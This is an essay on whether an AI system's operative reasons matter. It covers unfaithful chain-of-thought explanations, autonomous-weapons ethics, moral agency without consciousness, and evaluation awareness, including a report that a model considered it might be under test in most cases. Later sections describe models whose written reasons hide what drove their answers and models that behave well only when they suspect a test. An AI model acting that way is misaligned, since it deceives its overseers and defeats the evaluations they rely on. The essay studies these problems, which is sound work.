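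Many models now write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that this text, called a chain of thought, can be seriously misleading about how the model reached its verdict. In one experiment, they showed models a series of example questions in which the correct option was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for the next question, but their written reasoning argued for that answer on its merits and didn't mention the pattern. Kasat and colleagues note that Chen and colleagues found similar failures in 2025 in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, more advanced models built to reason at length.

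The same thing could happen with the borrowed weapon. Suppose "keep it" is option (A), and a model chooses it and writes a sensible paragraph about the danger. If someone swaps the options and the model chooses (A) again, this time with a sensible paragraph about the owner's property rights, neither paragraph gave the actual reason for its choice. Its first answer was correct because the right option was listed as (A).

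The timing of an explanation also seems to affect its content. MINT Lab describes a study by Samway and colleagues of more than 50 models and 640 versions of the runaway trolley case. Models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before answering, and more to consequences when they explained an answer they had already given. Both considerations might have influenced the answer, and each explanation might have left one of them out. But someone who read only the later explanations would misunderstand how the models had reasoned beforehand.

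What a model writes as its reasoning can still change its verdict, even if the text leaves out other things that affected it. In a 2023 study by Ma and colleagues, which MINT Lab also describes, asking a model to reason step by step made it 4 per cent less accurate on a set of moral questions, while asking it to consider how things might have been different made it 9 to 16 per cent more accurate.

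Lazar, who is generally optimistic, agrees that current models can easily produce a justification for any side of a question. He thinks researchers should look at whether a model's judgements fit together. In one experiment, he and his colleagues took 100 statements and wrote seven versions of each, varying only the amount of something that made the option better. Models then chose between these and other options. A model with coherent preferences should choose better versions more often. The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent on this measure, compared with 10 per cent for a model that had only learned to predict text. The training that follows text prediction seems to do more than teach models to sound principled, though choices between statements may not predict what a model would do as an agent.

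In one respect, a model's operative reasons are easier to study than a person's. Researchers can give a model the same case thousands of times and change one detail, with no memory of earlier trials, whereas the coveter would remember his first decision about the weapon. Libert and colleagues ran 10,500 trials on each of their models. To test whether the danger affects a model's verdict about the weapon, researchers could make the owner calm, then make him mad again but reword the story, swap the options and add a foul smell. If the verdict changes only when the owner's state of mind does, that is better evidence that the danger affects the verdict than anything the model writes about danger, unless the model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it.

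## When an artificial agent's reasons matter

A weapon that chooses its own targets might one day spare every civilian and accept every surrender. In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that there would still be a moral objection to using it. Even if it always chose as a good soldier would, they thought, it could not choose for a good soldier's reasons. Their argument has five steps:

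1. Whoever or whatever decides to kill a person in war should decide for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, an agent needs mental states, such as beliefs and desires.
3. Autonomous weapons lack these states, which probably require consciousness.
4. So autonomous weapons cannot act for the right reasons.
5. So there is a moral objection to letting them decide whom to kill, however well they decide.

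Purves and his colleagues also argued that no computer code can capture moral judgement, but in their argument about reasons they grant that the weapon makes no mistakes. Michael Robillard's reply, *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), calls the objection "pro tanto", meaning that other considerations, such as the number of lives saved, could outweigh it.

### Whether soldiers need the right reasons

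The first premise has a long history. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins say in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that Christian writers on war have consistently cared about the state of a soldier's will, and that Augustine thought soldiers themselves should fight for the right reasons.

Purves and his colleagues support the premise with an example that Dombrovszki (2021) quotes at length in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*. A sociopath joins the army of a country that is defending itself, perhaps because he loves following orders. He kills many enemy soldiers and obeys the rules about sparing civilians and limiting force. He takes no pleasure in anyone's suffering, but he never sees it as a reason not to do something. They argue that anyone who objects to sending this man to war should also object to sending the weapon.

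The example is persuasive, but perhaps only because readers worry about what the man would do next. Someone who loves orders and is indifferent to suffering would probably carry out a massacre if an officer told him to, and this may trouble readers even though the story stipulates that he keeps to the rules. If their unease disappears once they are sure he will never break a rule, it was about his future conduct rather than his reasons.

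Dombrovszki objects that the traditional requirement of right intention applies to the people who take a country to war. Soldiers act under orders, so it may be enough for their commanders to have it. He adds that the resemblance to the sociopath is deliberate, because armies want machines without moral feelings that will follow directions precisely. The first point is better, since a feature is not acceptable just because an army wants it.

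Skerker and colleagues, two of whom helped make the original argument, concede that it "cuts both ways", because a weapon that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act out of hatred or revenge either. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that such a weapon is morally preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right reasons.

Suppose that soldiers make 100 decisions to kill, 90 for good reasons and 10 out of hatred, and that a weapon would make the same decisions for no reason at all. The soldiers' ten decisions made out of hatred break both the rule that nobody should kill out of hatred and the rule that whoever kills should have a good reason. The weapon never breaks the first rule, but it breaks the second 100 times. The first premise is the rule requiring a good reason, and Purves and his colleagues made their sociopath indifferent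 rather than cruel so that the example would support it.

Skerker and colleagues avoid this problem with a different argument. They suggest that soldiers on both sides in effect give the enemy permission to kill them, but only because each can understand what a life is worth to the person living it. A weapon has no plans of its own and no death to fear, so it can't understand this, and so soldiers can't give it the same permission. A wounded soldier can reasonably resent an officer who sent a machine to shoot him, but not an enemy soldier who shot him. Their argument requires the killer to be capable of acting for moral reasons, whether or not he does.

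Oddly, this means that a soldier who kills out of hatred, but within the rules, does not violate the agreement, while an officer who sends a machine to kill the same person without hatred does. The argument also depends on the view that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill, and Skerker and colleagues say they are not trying to convince people who reject that view.

Madock (2024) raises another objection in *Robot warfare*. He imagines nations agreeing to fight a war with robots alone, in an area without civilians. Nobody gets hurt, yet he thinks Purves and his colleagues would have to forbid it. But their first premise is about decisions to kill people, and this war involves no such decisions. Madock is more convincing when he says that minimising human suffering matters more than a weapon's reasons. Purves and his colleagues can partly agree, since they allow that saving lives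 could outweigh their objection.

The argument might also rule out driverless cars, which may sometimes have to choose whom to endanger. Purves and his colleagues reply that cars have a peaceful purpose and rarely make such choices, whereas weapons make them constantly. Dombrovszki answers that enemy soldiers are legitimate targets, so only accidental civilian deaths should count in the comparison. This misses the original argument, which concerns how the weapon decides to kill anyone, including a legitimate target. Still, Purves and his colleagues show only that cars raise the problem less often. If a car's fatal choice is acceptable because driverless cars save lives overall, a weapon's might be acceptable for the same reason.

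### Agent or tool

Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, argues that if an autonomous weapon is an agent in the morally relevant sense, it can act for moral reasons and bear responsibility, and people might wrong it by making it fight their wars. If it isn't, responsibility lies with the people who designed and deployed it, to the extent that they could have foreseen the harm. Those people can have good reasons, so it doesn't seem to matter that the weapon has none.

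Suppose a borrower who has to go away leaves the borrowed weapon in a cupboard whose lock opens only for someone who passes a test of calmness. The owner arrives raving, and the cupboard stays shut. The lock has no reasons, but the borrower chose it to prevent an injury, and nobody would object to the result.

It is different if the borrower trained the lock on thousands of examples and can't tell what it learned. Perhaps the cupboard stayed shut because the owner was wearing a hat. The borrower still had a good reason for installing the lock, but that reason doesn't explain why the cupboard stayed shut today, so the result is correct by accident.

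Skerker and colleagues accept that a simple weapon is only a tool, but they deny that a weapon able to follow the rules of war as well as soldiers do must be a moral agent. Soldiers break the rules through three kinds of mistake. They may get the facts wrong, for example by mistaking a camera for a gun. They may know the facts but weigh the moral considerations badly. Or they may judge correctly but react too slowly or miss. A machine without the capacities of a moral agent could have a better overall record than soldiers by making fewer mistakes of fact and execution.

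Suppose that in every 1,000 decisions soldiers make 20 mistakes of fact, 5 of moral weighing and 10 of execution, while the machine makes 4 of fact, 15 of moral weighing and 1 of execution. The machine makes fewer mistakes in total, 20 compared with 35, but it makes three times as many moral mistakes, so it no longer always chooses as a good soldier would. An army could object to those moral mistakes without asking whether the machine can act for reasons.

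### Moral zombies

Carissa Véliz argued in 2021 that algorithms are "moral zombies". In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. Véliz thinks something that has never felt pain can't understand what it is to inflict it. In her view, things that feel nothing can't value anything either, so they can't act for moral reasons.

Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that a machine could in principle have the beliefs, desires and concepts that a moral agent needs without being conscious. In one example, Kaitlyn takes her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but having that belief doesn't feel like anything. In another, Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, and she can want it without any feeling of longing. People also use moral concepts, such as equality,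 that have no obvious connection with feeling.

The examples don't quite prove this. Kaitlyn and Thea are conscious people who have some mental states they don't feel. Véliz could reply that Thea's wish for a marker counts as a desire only because Thea can feel satisfied or disappointed. Pain is also a harder case than equality, although people born unable to feel physical pain can learn that it is wrong to hurt others. So Semler gives a reason to doubt the third premise of the argument about weapons, but someone who defends the premise can still reject that reason. Semler also doesn't claim that existing AI systems have moral concepts.

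For many purposes, this dispute doesn't need to be settled. Whether or not a model can act for a reason in the full sense, some feature of a case leads it to its verdict. If its verdict about the weapon changes when the owner's state of mind changes, but not when his hat does, then the danger is its operative reason in a thinner sense that doesn't require consciousness. Moral competence, as Haas and colleagues define it, requires only this, so a moral zombie could have it, though the lock that responded to the hat does not.

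### Four uses of an answer

How much a model's reasons matter depends on how people use its answers. Suppose a man has borrowed a weapon and asks a model whether to return it. The model's answer is that he should keep it because the owner has gone mad and might hurt someone. If the man checks and sees that this is true, he now has the right reason himself, and it doesn't matter whether the model produced its answer by chance.

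A correct answer is enough here because the borrower can supply the reasons himself, but he can check only what he is able to judge. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) cites research in which leading models were more persuasive than expert human debaters. If a model can make a bad argument sound good, a person may check the argument and still be fooled.

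Now suppose a storage depot lets the model decide who gets their belongings back. Nobody checks each decision, and some cases will be ones nobody foresaw. If the model makes no mistakes in 1,000 randomly chosen test cases, the manager can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 0.3 per cent, but only for cases of the same kind. A model that has learned to refuse anyone who shouts may do very well when the violent people in the test cases all shout, but fail when a violent man asks politely.

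Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, explains why this is less of a problem for narrow tasks. A good move in chess is one that makes winning more likely, so a chess program doesn't need a wider idea of what is good. No such definition works for a machine that may face any situation. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed machines that learn what people prefer and try to satisfy those preferences. Sparks objects that whole societies have preferred to keep some people in subservient roles because of their race or gender. He concludes that a generally intelligent machine must be able to ask whether any goal it has is right.

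The depot may not need that much, but it does need a model that responds to danger and ownership rather than to something that was only correlated with them in training. So if a policy has to cover new cases, the reasons the model acts on matter, even if it cannot reflect on them.

An owner whom the depot turns away may also demand to know why. Henselmans and colleagues argue that when models affect people's lives, their actions must be justifiable to those people. They tested nine models on 200 dilemmas without a clear answer. For each response, another model identified the main type of argument, such as an appeal to consequences, and asked the standard critical questions for that type. The models usually defended their responses well. Judges found at least one failure in about 18 per cent of the defences they scored, and the models were much more likely to weaken a claim under questioning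 than to contradict themselves.

Henselmans and colleagues also compared the reasoning that models wrote before a verdict with the justification they gave afterwards. The reasoning, or a summary of it, was available for eight models. Each of these used a different main type of argument in the two texts for at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Consequences were the main argument in about 8 per cent of the reasoning but 16 per cent of the justifications. Some of this difference may come from the labelling, since a single model assigned the labels and a text that mentions both values and consequences could reasonably get either. Turpin's experiments showed that even the earlier reasoning may leave out what produced the verdict.

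Suppose the depot's model turned the owner away because he had once paid a bill late, but the reason it gave was that he was dangerous. If he is dangerous, the decision is correct. But he might spend his whole appeal arguing that he is harmless, and never get to challenge the use of the late payment against him. The depot could ask an official to decide the case afresh and give her own reasons, as the Commission had to do after *Chenery*. If the depot wants the model's decision to stand, the stated reasons need to be the ones that produced it.

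After a year without complaints, the manager may want to praise the model. On most accounts of moral worth, an agent deserves praise only if it acted for moral reasons in the full sense, or from a concern for doing right. If Véliz is correct, there is no agent to praise. On Semler's view, a future machine could deserve praise, but a good record would not be enough, as Kant's shopkeeper shows.

Blame may be easier to justify. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that because military robots will sometimes make mistakes, they should be able to interpret and respond to people's expressions of blame. Blaming a robot could then help correct it, whether or not it deserved the blame.

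The manager may instead want to trust the model with more important work that nobody will monitor. For that, she needs to know why it has behaved well so far.

### Good conduct under test

A model may behave well because it thinks it is being tested. Suppose one model avoids harming people because of what the harm would do to them, and another avoids it only when it suspects it is being tested. Both will pass every test that they recognise as a test. If a manager thought there was a 10 per cent chance that her model was the second kind, her estimate should still be 10 per cent after it passes such a test.

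This possibility is hard to rule out for current models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported an example in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96 per cent of cases in its test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model's conduct fits its developers' intentions.

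This doesn't show that the model behaved well because of its suspicion. A waiter who suspects that a customer is a restaurant critic may still treat her as he treats everyone else. But it leaves researchers with little evidence about what the model does when it suspects nothing. At that rate, a test with 1,000 cases would contain only 40 in which the model did not consider the possibility that it was being tested. If it misbehaved in 2 per cent of such cases and never in the others, the test would have about a 45 per cent chance of finding no misbehaviour.

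METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, raised a related problem in its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (its models pursuing aims that their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

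Anthropic may therefore have reached a correct conclusion with an inadequate argument, like the tipsy coachman. But limited capabilities support that conclusion only while they stay limited. A man too weak to lift a weapon can't hurt anyone with it, whatever he wants, but his neighbours can't infer from this what he will do when he is stronger.

Anthropic tries to shape its models' reasons as well as their behaviour. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude, which describes the values and character it wants the model to have. The company writes that it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules, and that it tries to explain the rules it does impose. It argues that rules don't cover every situation, and that a model trained to follow them rigidly may learn the wrong lesson. For example, a model that must always recommend professional help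 in emotional conversations might learn to care more about avoiding blame than about the person it is talking to. Anthropic also thinks that values merely imposed from outside are likely to be brittle, whereas values Claude understands and endorses should be more robust.

Besides explaining its reasons to Claude, Anthropic sets a few absolute prohibitions and asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. It also says Claude's commitment to safety should not depend on Claude accepting the company's arguments for it.

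Explaining a reason to a model does not guarantee that the model will act on it. The model might learn only to recite Anthropic's explanations, like the copier with his neighbour's reason. To check whether it also acts on them, researchers would need cases where the explanation implies an answer but the rule doesn't, and where the model has no reason to suspect a test.

### When reliable results may be enough

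In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) argues it is a mistake to demand access to a language model's inner reasons. The model's decisions depend on billions of parameters, and Brophy argues that looking for a coherent reason among them treats the model as if it had a human mind. Brophy thinks that before using a model for morally important decisions, people should ask whether it reliably behaves much as a human moral agent would. It should respond to the relevant facts, accept correction and give satisfactory explanations, but it doesn't have to understand anything.

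This standard is enough for many tools. We don't need to ask whether a smoke alarm cares about people, because it has one job, its makers can test it in most of the conditions it will meet, and it can't recognise a test and behave better during it.

A language model in charge of a depot has none of these advantages. Brophy proposes ten criteria for such systems, including keeping to ethical values across diverse situations and resisting manipulation. Both criteria concern situations nobody has observed yet, and evidence about what produces a model's decisions is also evidence about how it will behave in those situations. So even someone who cares only about results has a reason to care about a model's operative reasons, though not necessarily about whether it is conscious.

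A deeper disagreement concerns explanations. Brophy accepts reasons that a model constructs after its decision, as long as people can assess them and they are sound. Brophy's own example of a system that such criteria could apply to is an autonomous bus. If the bus swerves and a passenger wants to know whether swerving was right, a sound argument answers her question, even if it played no part in the decision. But if the bus drives past a woman at a stop, and she suspects that it did so because she uses a wheelchair, she wants to know why it actually drove past. A good reason that it might have had, but didn't, doesn't answer her question.
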